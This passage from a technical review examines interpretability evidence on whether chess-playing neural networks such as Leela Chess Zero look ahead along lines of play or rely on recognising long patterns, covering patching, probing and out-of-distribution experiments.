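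A more demanding version would probe for the value of individual moves. In the position with the queen sacrifice on e8, researchers would lower the estimate for that move alone and check whether the network switches to the engine's second choice. The edit has to avoid the direction that the final layer uses to set that move's probability, because changing it would alter the output without changing any evaluation. To show that it detects more than move probability, the probe also has to predict the move's value better than the network's own probabilities do.

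*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026) describes edits to the internal board representation of a chess network trained only on moves. The probes were most accurate in later layers, but the edits worked best in earlier ones. An experiment that edits a network's apparent estimate of who is winning should therefore try every layer, because editing only where the probe is most accurate could give a misleading result.

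*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* examines DeepMind's largest action-value network. A linear probe on the network's activations detected pins much better than probes on the raw board or on an untrained network, and pushing the activations along the pin direction changed the network's value predictions. But an equal push along a nearly perpendicular direction, which represented only a king being in line with a long-range piece, changed them more. Its recommended move rarely changed. An experiment that edits a network's estimate of who is winning would therefore need comparison edits along the directions for material and king safety, as well as along random directions, and researchers should count how often the network plays a different move.

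## Does the network look ahead along the expert's line of play?

The most detailed evidence that a chess network uses information about later moves comes from Leela Chess Zero, whose policy head learned to copy the visit counts of a tree search. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without that search, so it had to choose a move in a single pass. If the network has learned to do part of the search internally, it should contain information about later moves, and that information should affect its choice.

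### One token per square

Leela's 64 tokens are the squares of the board, so researchers can examine what the network stores on h4, or what an attention head carries from h4 to g6. This is especially useful because the policy head scores each move from just two of the final vectors, the one for the square the piece leaves and the one for the square where it lands. Anything the network computes about moving a knight to g6 must therefore reach one of those two squares by the last layer to affect the move's score. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores information about later moves on the squares where those moves start or end. In the puzzle where White gives up a knight on g6 and then moves a rook from d4 to h4 for checkmate, information about the checkmate should be stored on d4 or h4.

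Leela normally receives the last eight positions of the game. The researchers wanted to alter boards without inventing a matching history, so they fine-tuned the network to use only the current position. It played as well as before.

### Choosing the puzzles and the altered boards

Many good moves need no look-ahead, such as capturing an undefended queen. To find positions that probably do need it, Jenner and colleagues started with about 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose solutions were at least three moves long. They then used a much smaller and weaker Leela network, with 390,000 parameters against the main network's 109 million, as a filter. A puzzle had to meet three conditions:

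- The weak network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10%.
- The main network gave each of them at least 50%.
- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so there was one obvious line to look for.

About 22,500 puzzles passed. The requirement that Leela solve the puzzle was a practical one. A network that fails may be looking ahead along a wrong line, and there are too many wrong lines to check. (Sandmann and colleagues later repeated the tests on puzzles that the same network seems to solve internally but answers wrongly.)

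The filtering also changed the mix of puzzles. In 83% of those that passed, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. Before filtering, the figure was 47%.

The weak network also helped choose the altered boards for activation patching. For each puzzle, a program tried a few hundred small changes, each of which added a pawn, removed a pawn or moved some other piece. A change qualified if it cut Leela's probability for the original solution to below 10% but barely changed the weak network's prediction for that move. Among the qualifying changes, the program chose the one that changed the weak network's predictions least. An enemy pawn that attacks g6 would obviously spoil the knight move, so adding one would usually change the weak network's predictions. A change that barely affects those predictions is more likely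 to matter only later in the line.

In the knight puzzle, Black's pawn leaves h7 to capture the knight, which opens the h-file for the rook. The altered board differs on h6, which lies between h4 and Black's king.

### Where the follow-up matters

Jenner and colleagues patched in activations from the altered board, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how far the log odds of the right move fell. For a probability p,

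log odds = log(p / (1 − p)).

In the early layers, the altered square mattered most, because it was the only difference between the two inputs. In the last layers, the destination of the first move mattered most, because the policy head reads it directly. But in the middle layers, patching the square where the player's follow-up (the third move of the line) would land also had a large effect. In the knight puzzle, this square is h4. Patching the follow-up square in layer 10 cut the log odds by 1.88 on average, which is enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%, or one of 90% to 58%.

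For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the destinations of the first move and the follow-up. These effects averaged only 0.55, which would lower a probability of 50% to about 37%. The comparison is demanding because it picks the most important of 61 squares after their effects are measured, while the solution fixes the follow-up's square in advance.

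The averages hide a lot of variation between puzzles, though. In a 2024 interview with Filan, *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said that some puzzles showed basically no effect even after all the filtering. He thought many of those he had checked by hand had reasonable explanations, but accepted that readers might not be convinced.

The square of the opponent's reply was not comparably important on its own. Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why. The reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or removing the opponent's best reply may not make the first move worse.

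In the published version of the paper, Jenner and colleagues repeated the interventions and measured the value head's estimate of White's or Black's chance of winning, which fell in much the same way. Information about the follow-up therefore affects both the move and the estimate of who is winning, as we'd expect if the network detected the checkmate and counted it as a win. But Leela's value head learned from game results, so this doesn't show whether imitation alone would produce the same link.

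### How the information gets back to the first move

Information on h4 can affect the knight move only if something carries it to g6 or to the knight's starting square. When the researchers patched Leela's 360 attention heads one at a time, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had by far the largest average effect.

Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Each weight controls how much information passes from one square to the other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, L12H12's largest weight was the one that carries information from the follow-up's destination to the first move's destination. When Jenner and colleagues set that single weight to zero, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5 (enough to lower its probability from 50% to 18%) in more than 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

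Zeroing just one of about 1.5 million attention weights can have a remarkably large effect. But in most puzzles the effect was smaller, so L12H12 can't be the only route. Its role also depends on the kind of puzzle. In the 17% of puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights did more damage than zeroing this one.

The researchers also tested whether the network uses the consequences of the follow-up. Some of Leela's heads mostly connect squares that are a knight's move apart, and others do the same for bishops or rooks. The researchers identified 78 such heads by eye. When the follow-up was a rook move, they blocked the information that the rook heads carried from the move's destination to every square except the one where the rook started. In the knight puzzle, the network could then still represent the rook's move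 to h4, but it would be harder for it to work out what the rook attacks from there. The researchers used only puzzles with lines longer than three moves, so that the network still had something to work out after the follow-up.

This lowered the log odds of the right move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking heads for the other pieces, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect. A network that treated the follow-up as just the next step in a familiar sequence would need little information about what the rook does once it arrives. The result is therefore harder to explain unless Leela makes some use of the follow-up's effects. It doesn't prove that Leela evaluates the later position, because the heads probably have other functions too.

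### Reading the follow-up from the activations

The probe copied the way an attention head compares two squares. It took the activations on the first move's destination, h_first, and gave every square y a score:

s(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_first).

Here h_y is the 768-number vector on square y, and U and V are learned matrices that compress each vector to 32 numbers. The probe predicts the square with the highest score. Applied after layer 12, it found the follow-up's destination in 92% of test puzzles. The same kind of probe scored 15% on a randomly initialised copy of Leela, and a blind guess among 64 squares would score under 2%.

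The random copy shows that the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself. A stricter baseline would be a probe given the board and the first move, like the one that closed more than half of the gap in Razlighi and colleagues' experiment. The rook's move to h4 is much easier to guess once we know that White gives up a knight on g6. The puzzles also have a single clear line that Leela can follow, so the 92% is weak evidence of how well the probe would do in messier positions.

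Jenner told Filan that if the probe were the only evidence, he would be "pretty worried" about any claim about the network's mechanism. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often harmed Leela's play, but so did other changes of a similar size. He also had no experiment in which adding a direction from the probe made Leela choose a different, predicted move. The evidence that Leela *uses* the follow-up therefore comes from patching and ablation, which mostly made the right move less likely. It doesn't include a case where researchers replaced one planned follow-up with another and Leela then chose the first move that suited the new one.

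### Longer lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the same network and examined moves further along the line of play. The study used Jenner and colleagues' puzzles and about 2,200 others with solutions exactly seven moves long, in which the seventh move is the solver's fourth.

The evidence for look-ahead is weaker for moves further in the future. Patching the destination of the fifth move had a noticeable effect in most groups of puzzles, and a strong one in some. For the seventh move, the effect was small, and a probe did only slightly better on the trained network than on a random one. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of how far the network can look ahead.

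How much a later move mattered depended on where the pieces landed just before it:

| The three moves ending with the later move | Importance of the later move's square |
|---|---|
| The player moves to a square, the opponent captures there, and the player moves elsewhere | Strongest |
| All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| The opponent moves to a new square and the player's next move lands there too | Weakest |

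The order was the same whether the later move was the third or the fifth, but less clear for the seventh. L12H12 followed roughly the same pattern. In some groups of puzzles, it carried information to the first move's destination from the destination of the fifth move as well as the third. This suggests that Leela reuses one mechanism at several distances instead of learning a separate one for each, although a few groups didn't fit the pattern.

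L12H12 was also more important in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, was more active in lines that didn't. In several groups, no single head mattered much. Probes could also find the opponent's future moves, even though patching the squares of those moves had little direct effect. Cruz says these experiments can't settle whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

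### Two lines at once

Jenner and colleagues studied only one line in each puzzle. To look for a second line, Cruz searched more than 4 million Lichess puzzles for positions in which Leela gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves. Each first move had to lead to a clear reply and a clear follow-up. The two first moves could not share a square, and neither could the two follow-ups. Only 609 puzzles met these conditions.

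Patching the destination square of the follow-up to one of the two options often made Leela more likely to play the other option. So the network seems to hold information about later moves on both lines. The attention head L12H12 carried information from each follow-up to the first move of the same line, but little between the lines.

This does not demonstrate that Leela compares the two lines. The policy's probabilities have to add up to 100%, so lowering one move's probability raises the probability of others. Suppose two moves have a probability of 50% each, and patching lowers the alternative's score (its log-probability before rescaling to 100%) by 1. The alternative then drops to 27% and the main move rises to 73%, although the main move's score has not changed. The effects were also fairly small, and the groups Cruz reports contain 36 to 111 puzzles.

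### Separate pathways for candidate moves

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* studied BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network, without deciding in advance which squares or heads to examine. A single number inside a network is hard to interpret because it usually takes part in many unrelated computations. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for each attention and feed-forward layer. Each substitute approximates its layer's output as a combination of *features*, which are meant to have meanings that people can recognise. It has 16,384 features but uses only about 30 on any one square. Some features had a clear meaning, such as one that was active only on squares with an enemy knight, but others remained hard to interpret. The substitutes are also imperfect copies, and in some layers they miss a substantial part of the original output.

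Two features in the last layer track who is winning. The "high value" feature is meant to be active when the network predicts a value above 0.8, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). In the researchers' sample, 89.9% of its activations occurred on such predictions, but it was active for only 41.6% of them. For the "low value" feature, meant for predictions below −0.8, the figures were 83.1% and 77.7%. Both features probably serve the value head, which reads that layer's output. They confirm that BT4 represents who is winning, as its developers trained it to, but they appear too late in the network to have much influence on how it works out its move.

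To find what supports a move, the researchers removed active features one at a time and measured how the move's probability changed. They call the features with the largest effects, together with their influence on each other, the move's reasoning pathway. For the knight puzzle, the pathway included features on g6 for the defending pawn on h7 and a cluster of features on h4 for the rook's attack. An attention feature in the last layer then carried information about the checkmate back to g6. This is a single example, but it shows the same route in a different network, using a different method.

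The paper also compared the pathways of the network's two top-ranked moves. It measured their overlap by taking the 100 most influential features for each move and dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. The last column of the table converts the average overlap into an approximate number of shared features.

| Positions | Average overlap | Shared features out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
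| Ordinary positions | 7.05% | about 13 |
| Favourite ahead by at least 80 percentage points | 1.63% | about 3 |
| Favourite ahead by at most 20 percentage points | 8.39% | about 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | about 24 |
| Features chosen at random | 0.17% | fewer than 1 |

The pathways also have little influence on each other. In positions with a clear favourite, removing a feature changed later features in the same pathway by an average of 67.1%, but changed features in the other move's pathway by only 1.8%. The paper concludes that BT4 reasons about candidate moves in parallel.

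Part of this separation comes from the network's design. The policy head scores each move from that move's two squares, so the influential features have to gather there. By the last layer, nearly all of their influence comes from those squares. A network that scored every move with simple rules and never looked ahead could also have separate pathways.

### Is this search?

Leela seems to do a limited form of each part of a search. It holds information about follow-ups to more than one candidate move, this information affects the moves' scores, and the policy's probabilities depend on how those scores compare. In positions like Cruz's, this could be a narrow search, with one short line for each promising move. Leela could also be scoring each move separately, with a likely follow-up as just one of the factors in its score.

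In conversation with Filan, Jenner described two algorithms that would count as look-ahead. The network could start from a possible checkmate and find a move that prepares for it. Or it could go through its possible moves and evaluate each one by looking at good follow-ups. The published experiments don't distinguish between these.

He also described an unpublished test on a few positions where two different first moves each start a winning attack. Interfering with one of the moves left Leela's estimate of its winning chances high. Interfering with both lowered the estimate by more than the sum of the two separate effects. This is the expected result if the estimate depends on the network's best option, as it would in a search. Jenner's team never found a way to run the test on many puzzles.

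A proper search also has to account for the opponent's choice of reply. If one reply to the knight move allows checkmate and another leaves White a knight down, White should judge the move by the second reply, because Black would choose it. The main look-ahead experiments don't test this, because they use puzzles with one obvious reply. A useful test would give Black one losing reply and one saving reply, then remove the network's information about the saving reply. If Leela takes the opponent's best reply into account, the probability it assigns to the knight move should rise.

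One of BT4's mistakes suggests that it doesn't always look even one move ahead. In a position analysed in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When the researchers copied a feature that marks squares covered by Black's rook onto h7, the queen move fell to 9.3%. That makes sense, because the capture wouldn't be checkmate if the rook defended the pawn. But removing White's pawn on g2, which has no bearing on the checkmate, raised the queen move to 91.7%. A program that played the queen move on an internal board and checked for legal replies would find the checkmate with or without the g2 pawn.

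Such failures are rare. In a large sample of puzzles, BT4 solved 99.6% of those with checkmate in one, 89.0% of those with checkmate in three and 70.7% of those with checkmate in five. A checkmate in five takes nine moves, counting both players' turns, which is further ahead than Cruz could detect a signal in the older network. BT4 therefore probably finds some of the right first moves without representing the whole line.

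### What imitating a search can teach

The training targets for Leela's policy head never included a line of play. In a position like the knight puzzle, the target would show that most of the search's visits went to the knight move, but it would include nothing about the rook. The look-ahead results therefore suggest that a network can learn part of a search's computation from a summary of its output.

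Other parts of Leela's training also helped it look ahead, though. Its training games continued after each sacrifice, so it also learned to find the follow-up in positions where the opponent had already captured, and it could reuse that knowledge a couple of moves earlier. Its value head was also trained to predict the result of the game before checkmate appeared on the board, which favored learning about later moves in the shared layers. Nobody has separated the effects of these influences.

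How often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play is also unknown. The 22,500 puzzles were about 2.5% of the starting set, which contained only puzzles. In the interview, Jenner guessed that Leela always does some look-ahead, but that simpler rules are often enough to choose the move.

### What remains open for bare moves

A network that learns only from the expert's chosen moves might still develop look-ahead, because to predict the knight sacrifice in a new position, it needs some way to tell whether the rook's checkmate works. When a position has only one winning move, a good search gives that move most of the visits and Stockfish chooses it too, so the two training targets are almost identical. The targets differ more in positions with several reasonable moves, where visit counts also show how much the search explored each alternative. The largest difference may be that a pure cloning network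 has no value head.

Jenner and colleagues suggest that DeepMind's search-free action-value network, which learned from Stockfish's win percentages, may also look ahead internally, since it is about as strong as the Leela network they studied. Jenner was less confident about networks such as Chess-GPT that learn from sequences of moves. These networks tend to be weaker and have to reconstruct the board before they can plan on it. Researchers looking for later moves in such a network would have to rely on an imperfect probe of its reconstructed board.

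Maia-3 would be a convenient network to test next, because it imitates human moves and has one token per square, although it also learned from game results. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) removed each of Maia-3's 128 attention heads in turn while varying the rating of the player it imitated. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the heads that mattered for a move lay deeper on average. The shift was 0.88 layers for knight forks of the king and queen, and a little over half a layer for forks by other pieces.

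Deeper computation doesn't necessarily mean looking further ahead. Quiet moves and even blunders shifted in the same direction, and Litman found no clear difference between checkmates in one, two and three. Jenner and colleagues' patching test would measure lookahead more directly. If Maia-3 looks ahead more when it imitates stronger players, the square of the follow-up move should matter more as the rating rises.

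Researchers could isolate the effect of copying by training two networks with Leela's design on the same positions. One would learn from visit counts and game results, and the other only from the search's most-visited move, with no value head. Both would need to solve the test puzzles, so that weaker play couldn't explain a missing signal. If patching the square of the follow-up move had a similar effect in both networks, then training on the chosen moves alone would have been enough to teach look-ahead.

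## Is that planning, or recognition of long patterns?

In some puzzles, Leela's choice of move depends on information about a later move. If the network had learned to recognise patterns several moves long, it could have that information without calculating what the later move would lead to. A pseudonymous LessWrong author, p.b., argued for this explanation in comments on Jenner and colleagues' post summarising their look-ahead results, and then tested it.

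### The case for pattern recognition

Take the puzzle where White gives up a knight on g6 and then checkmates with a rook on h4. On p.b.'s account, Leela first learns that the knight move is often right when Black's king is on h8, a white queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to move to the h-file. For a while, it predicts the move even in positions where the sacrifice fails. It then learns the exceptions through further training. For example, the sacrifice doesn't work if Black has a bishop on d2, which can drop back to h6 and block the check, or a knight on g2, which can capture the rook on h4.

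A network that only recognized a long pattern would still need information about h4, because the pattern includes a condition on that square. Corrupting that information would make the knight move less likely, as it did in the patching experiments, and a probe could learn where the rook usually goes. p.b. therefore thinks these methods can't distinguish planning from pattern recognition, even in principle. Both kinds of network need the same information and differ only in how they get it.

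The two networks should behave differently in cases not covered by training. Suppose no training game included a piece blocking the rook's check. The pattern network might represent that a bishop on d2 can reach h6, but nothing would connect this to the knight sacrifice. A network that worked through the line would reach the position after the rook's check, find the block and reject the sacrifice. It could do this using what it had learned about blocking checks in other positions.

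Jenner sees a spectrum between planning and pattern recognition. A network could learn the exception only for these exact squares, or it could extend it to rook checkmates on any file, to bishop checkmates, or to a rook that traps a queen. Each extension would make the network's method more like a general procedure. Jenner guesses that Leela is somewhere in the middle, mainly because the same attention heads seem to handle future moves in a broad range of positions. p.b. replied that a broad pattern is still a pattern. For p.b., look-ahead means being able to tell with near certainty what happens in a line, even in a combination unlike any in the training data.

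### A test with composed problems

Leela has both a policy head and a value head, and p.b.'s test compares them. If the policy head favors the first move of a checkmating line because the network has found the checkmate, the value head should also rate the position as winning. That rating may stay low if the move comes from pattern recognition instead.

p.b. collected 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German chess problem association. Composers usually design such problems to be hard to guess, and the positions look unlike those in ordinary games. p.b. removed problems with invented rules and checked the rest with Stockfish, which left 54,424. In many of these, White is winning easily and the challenge is to win quickly, which Leela never trained to do. The final test therefore used only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move. In 1,274 of them, White can force checkmate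 in fewer than ten of its own moves.

Leela ranked the right first move highest in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems. It solved longer checkmates more often than short ones, although longer ones should be harder for a player who calculates. p.b. suspects that short problems have more surprising first moves because the composer has fewer later moves to do something clever in.

The value head's estimates didn't seem to reflect the wins either. In the checkmate problems that Leela solved, the value head gave White about a 40% chance of winning on average, however long the checkmate was. In the problems Leela missed, the average was about 30%. Even in solved problems, the estimate fell towards zero when White was far behind in material, which shouldn't matter to a player who has found a forced checkmate.

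A rough calculation suggests that the network saw the whole line in only a small share of the problems it solved. Suppose the value head outputs 95% when the network has found the win and 30% otherwise. An average of 40% on the solved problems would then mean that the network had found the win in only about 15% of them.

That calculation assumes that anything the policy head uses also reaches the value head. The two heads have different training targets, so one might use information that the other doesn't. Patching the follow-up's square affected both outputs in Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, which suggests that the heads use at least some of the same information. The finding about longer checkmates may also be specific to composed problems. On ordinary puzzles, the newer Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* did worse as the checkmates got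 longer.

### Lucky guesses

Jenner replied that these problems may be too hard for Leela. Many of the right first moves may look natural, so the network could find them without computing the lines that make them work. Jenner's team had tried to avoid this by discarding puzzles that a much weaker network could solve, but p.b. had not filtered the problems this way. If this explanation is right, the weaker network should also assign a fair amount of probability to the right first moves in p.b.'s problems. Jenner also predicted that Leela would be less confident on these problems, that it would often go wrong later in the line, and that patching would have smaller effects.

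p.b. had considered using a weaker network as a filter, but expected a different objection. Critics could then say that the test selected problems that small transformers are bad at and showed only that bigger transformers are bad at them too.

Both views are reasonable, and they are compatible. Jenner's team selected puzzles where look-ahead was likely, while p.b. selected problems where it would be difficult. A network could look a few moves ahead in clear tactical positions and guess when the line is long or strange.

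By the end of the exchange, Jenner and p.b. agreed on quite a lot. Jenner thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. Jenner had also said earlier that the look-ahead mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions than in the selected puzzles. p.b. accepted that the results fit a mixture in which the network relies mostly on pattern recognition and look-ahead occasionally helps.

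Jenner and p.b. still disagreed about whether there is a turning point between pattern recognition and search. p.b. expects a network that learns a real search algorithm to need less stored knowledge, so training should start to replace specific patterns with the general method. This happens in some small artificial tasks, but p.b. doubts that it happened in Leela. Jenner pictures a range from a lookup table to a brute-force search with no heuristics. Leela is far from both ends, and Jenner sees no obvious point between them where pattern recognition stops. Jenner also objected to p.b.'s claim that the test had ruled out a substantial role for deliberate calculation. That objection seems right, because the test problems were so unusual.

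### Unfamiliar positions

Chess960, or Fischer random chess, shuffles the pieces on each player's back row but keeps the aim of checkmate. This makes memorised openings nearly useless, but a program that searches can play much as it does in standard chess.

Ruoss and colleagues tested the smallest of their three main networks, with 9 million parameters, on Chess960. Its Lichess rating, mostly from games against other programs, was 2054 in ordinary chess and 1539 in Chess960. Lichess rates the two games separately, so the 515-point difference is only a rough measure of the drop in strength. This was also an action-value network, so it hadn't learned by copying moves.

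In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested a 270-million-parameter network that did learn by behavioural cloning, from DeepMind's best-move data. Some positions can be reached only by promoting pawns, because a player has more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. The researchers removed about 2.5 million of these positions from the training data, so they were new to the network when it was tested on them.

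| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's top move | One of Stockfish's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% |
| Puzzles with the removed kinds of material | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
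| Artificial positions with many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

The network seems to have learned how the pieces move well enough to cope with large changes to the board. In the puzzles with unfamiliar material, it made only four illegal moves, all with pinned pieces. In one, Black's queen move would have been checkmate if it hadn't exposed Black's own king to White's queen. Looking one move ahead would have caught the mistake, but the network handled most pins correctly.

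It also found the complete solution to 54.7% of the unfamiliar puzzles, close to its 58.8% on the ordinary ones. Memorised positions can't easily explain this, but long patterns could, because an extra queen on one side of the board needn't change a familiar attack on the other.

The lower agreement with Stockfish elsewhere is hard to interpret because a player with three queens may have many winning moves, whereas the puzzles have one clearly best move. The problem is worse in the artificial positions, where White has up to 15 knights and four rooks against a lone king. The network's move was among Stockfish's top ten in 13.8% of these cases. A random choice among 70 legal moves would do about as well, but many of the moves outside the top ten probably also win.

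Whole games give a better idea of how well the network adapted. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, Mészáros and colleagues' network scored 61% in ordinary chess and 36% in Chess960. The network opened by moving the c- or d-pawn two squares in 695 of 959 Chess960 starting positions, compared with 267 for Stockfish. But this preference can't explain the lower score, because full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games.

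The network's Lichess ratings were nearly the same in the two games, at 1550 and 1571. However, its opponents' ratings averaged 1572 in ordinary chess and 2041 in Chess960, and many more of the Chess960 opponents were people. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the gap is smaller on Lichess because people also rely on familiar patterns and openings.

These results show that the networks depend heavily on familiar kinds of position. They don't rule out look-ahead, because a network that looks ahead still needs learned judgement to choose which moves to consider and to evaluate the resulting positions. That judgement could be worse in unfamiliar positions.

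### Changing the aim

Chess960 changes where the pieces start, so a network could do badly there despite trying to give checkmate, or do well through habits that happen to carry over. Changing what counts as winning tests for a goal more directly, because a player that chooses moves for their outcome should choose different moves once it knows that a different outcome wins. Jenner acknowledges that the look-ahead results couldn't show whether Leela is trying to win or pursuing something else that usually goes with winning.

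In the chess variant Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king. White still wins by checkmate, but Black has to capture all of White's pieces. Mészáros and colleagues had their network play 500 games against five weakened versions of Fairy-Stockfish, an engine that supports chess variants. About 96% of its moves were legal, but the network finished last with a score of 15%.

The network won 31 of its 250 games as White and, according to the paper's game-by-game results, 45 of its 250 as Black. The paper mistakenly reports 76 wins as Black, which is the total for both colours, and concludes that the network played better with the new aim than with the usual one. Black also had an advantage across the tournament, winning about 58% of the games. The weakest version of Fairy-Stockfish won 40 games as White and 93 as Black, so it gained much more from playing Black than the network did.

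Horde also isn't a clean test of whether the network can adopt a new aim. Capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess, so a network that didn't represent the new aim would still make some progress as Black. The network's only input is the board, and the only sign there that the aim has changed is White's missing king. Its poor results are therefore weak evidence against its having a goal of checkmate, and better results wouldn't have been strong evidence that it had a flexible goal.

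### The "bag of heuristics" in Othello-GPT

A move in Othello is legal if it places a disc on an empty square and traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports that Othello-GPT rarely breaks either condition or plays out of turn. Its moves alone might suggest that the network has learned one short rule and applies it everywhere.

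OthelloGPT's internal workings look very different. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes an example that Lin and colleagues found in 2024. One neuron (a single unit in a feed-forward layer) responds when a player has just moved to a4 and both b4 and c4 are occupied. It then pushes the network's record of b4, c4 and d4 towards "opponent's disc". This rule applies only to that part of the board. It is sometimes wrong, because a disc on b4 or c4 may belong to the other player, and later layers have to correct the errors.

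In Othello, 1,036 patterns of discs can make a move legal. Lin and colleagues found that neurons in just three layers could detect about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly, with each neuron specialising in one move. Removing one of these neurons from the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by about 1.5% on average and hardly changed the probabilities of other moves. They concluded that the network probably uses a "bag of heuristics", many local rules whose combined effect is usually right, but they couldn't rule out that it also uses a single compact algorithm.

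The local rules may partly reflect how a transformer has to work. An Othello game can last 60 moves, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so the model can't update the board one move at a time. One commenter pointed out that any algorithm can look like many unrelated checks when a network performs all the steps in parallel. If a short description could generate the list of checks, it might be fair to call the list an algorithm.

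This partly supports p.b.'s view, because it shows that a network can appear to follow a general rule while relying on many specific ones. But Othello-GPT learned from random games, so its training didn't reward looking ahead. Leela also receives the whole board and applies the same weights to every square, which makes it easier to reuse a rule across different parts of the board, whereas Othello-GPT needed separate neurons for them.

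### What separates the readings?

Some evidence from inside the Leela networks fits recognition of long patterns well. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes a feature that responds to squares where an enemy rook or queen could give check, provided the piece can reach the square within two moves and at most two pieces are in the way. This description fits 98.3% of the activations that the researchers checked. So a single feature can hold information about a possible future move without the network playing through any moves. The network also gave too little weight to a checkmate in one until researchers removed an irrelevant pawn, which looks more like an imperfect pattern than a faulty calculation.

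Cruz found that Leela relies on different attention heads in different kinds of line. For example, when all three moves land on the same square, two heads in layer 11 matter more than L12H12. A single general procedure would probably vary less. But Leela seems to use L12H12 for moves at several distances, and separately learned patterns wouldn't obviously share a mechanism.

The best evidence that Leela does more than store a familiar sequence is the experiment that blocked information about what the follow-up piece does after it lands. The result makes a simple pattern an unlikely explanation, but a detailed enough pattern could include the squares that the rook attacks from h4. The result also can't show what would happen with a combination that training never covered.

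Looking further ahead should require more steps of computation, so the number of layers might also matter. Ruoss and colleagues trained action-value networks with different numbers of layers but the same number of parameters. The networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5% of puzzles. If the deeper networks had used their extra layers to look further ahead, we might expect them to do better. But their layers were narrower, and they may have been harder to train.

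p.b. suggested a more decisive experiment, in which a network is trained to predict both the best move and whether there is a forced checkmate. Researchers would remove examples of one tactical pattern from the checkmate training but not from the move training. The network would then learn which moves to play in those positions, but not that they lead to checkmate. A network that could look ahead could still find the checkmate by following its own predicted moves, whereas p.b. would expect one that relied on patterns to miss it.

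Jenner expected the network to succeed if the missing pattern was narrow, but was less sure about a broad one, such as every checkmate on the back row. The two predictions would share most of the network, so knowledge about the moves could help it recognise the checkmate without look-ahead. Success with a narrow pattern would therefore be weak evidence of look-ahead.

### Retraining on helpmates

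p.b. also proposed retraining Leela on *helpmates*, problems in which both sides cooperate to get one of the kings checkmated. Black might have to move its king into a corner or block its own escape squares with its pieces. These are terrible moves in ordinary chess, so habits of good play would often point the wrong way. In Horde, by contrast, the habit of capturing pieces still helps Black.

If Leela has a general way of following moves into the future, it could keep most of that and learn to look for replies that help White checkmate Black instead of replies that prevent it. p.b. would therefore expect Leela to learn helpmates quickly. If Leela mostly has patterns for attacking a player who resists, many of them would be useless in helpmates, and it should need far more examples.

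Jenner expects that retraining Leela would be faster than training a new network, but mostly because Leela has already learned things like how the pieces move and what checkmate looks like, which are closer to pattern recognition than to search. Fast learning would therefore be consistent with both planning and pattern recognition, and p.b. also thought the result would be hard to interpret.

Researchers could learn more from the experiment by leaving some types of helpmate out of the retraining and then testing the network on them. They could also compare Leela with a network that had learned the rules equally well from random legal games, which give no practice in attacking or defending. If Leela needed far fewer examples than that network and also solved the types left out of its retraining, general look-ahead would become the better explanation. This still wouldn't show that Leela had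 a replaceable goal before the retraining, because the retraining itself could have created the new goal. Jenner thinks Leela is quite unlikely to contain a general search that researchers could simply redirect to a different goal.

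## Does seeing a win make the network play it?

A network that looks ahead to a win may still play a different move. Sandmann and colleagues (2025, revised November 2026) found thousands of puzzles in which a middle layer of Leela ranked the winning move first but the network's output did not. They call these puzzles "forgotten".

### Reading a move from every layer

A transformer's output heads normally take only the last layer's activations as input. The *logit lens*, first used on language models, applies an output head to an earlier layer's activations, as if the network had stopped there. This can work because each layer adds to the residual stream, so the running total may already be in a form that the head can use.

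Leela doesn't simply add, though. After each attention or feed-forward step f, it also rescales the vector on every square:

h ← LayerNorm(α·h + f(h)).

Here α is about 2.34, and LayerNorm gives the numbers in the vector a standard mean and spread, then multiplies them by learned factors. The policy head is trained on vectors that have gone through all of these rescalings. Sandmann and colleagues therefore sent each middle-layer vector through the remaining layers with f set to zero, so those layers rescaled it but added nothing to it. They also dropped the constants that LayerNorm usually adds. Keeping them changed the share of puzzles solved at any layer by at most 2.7 percentage points.

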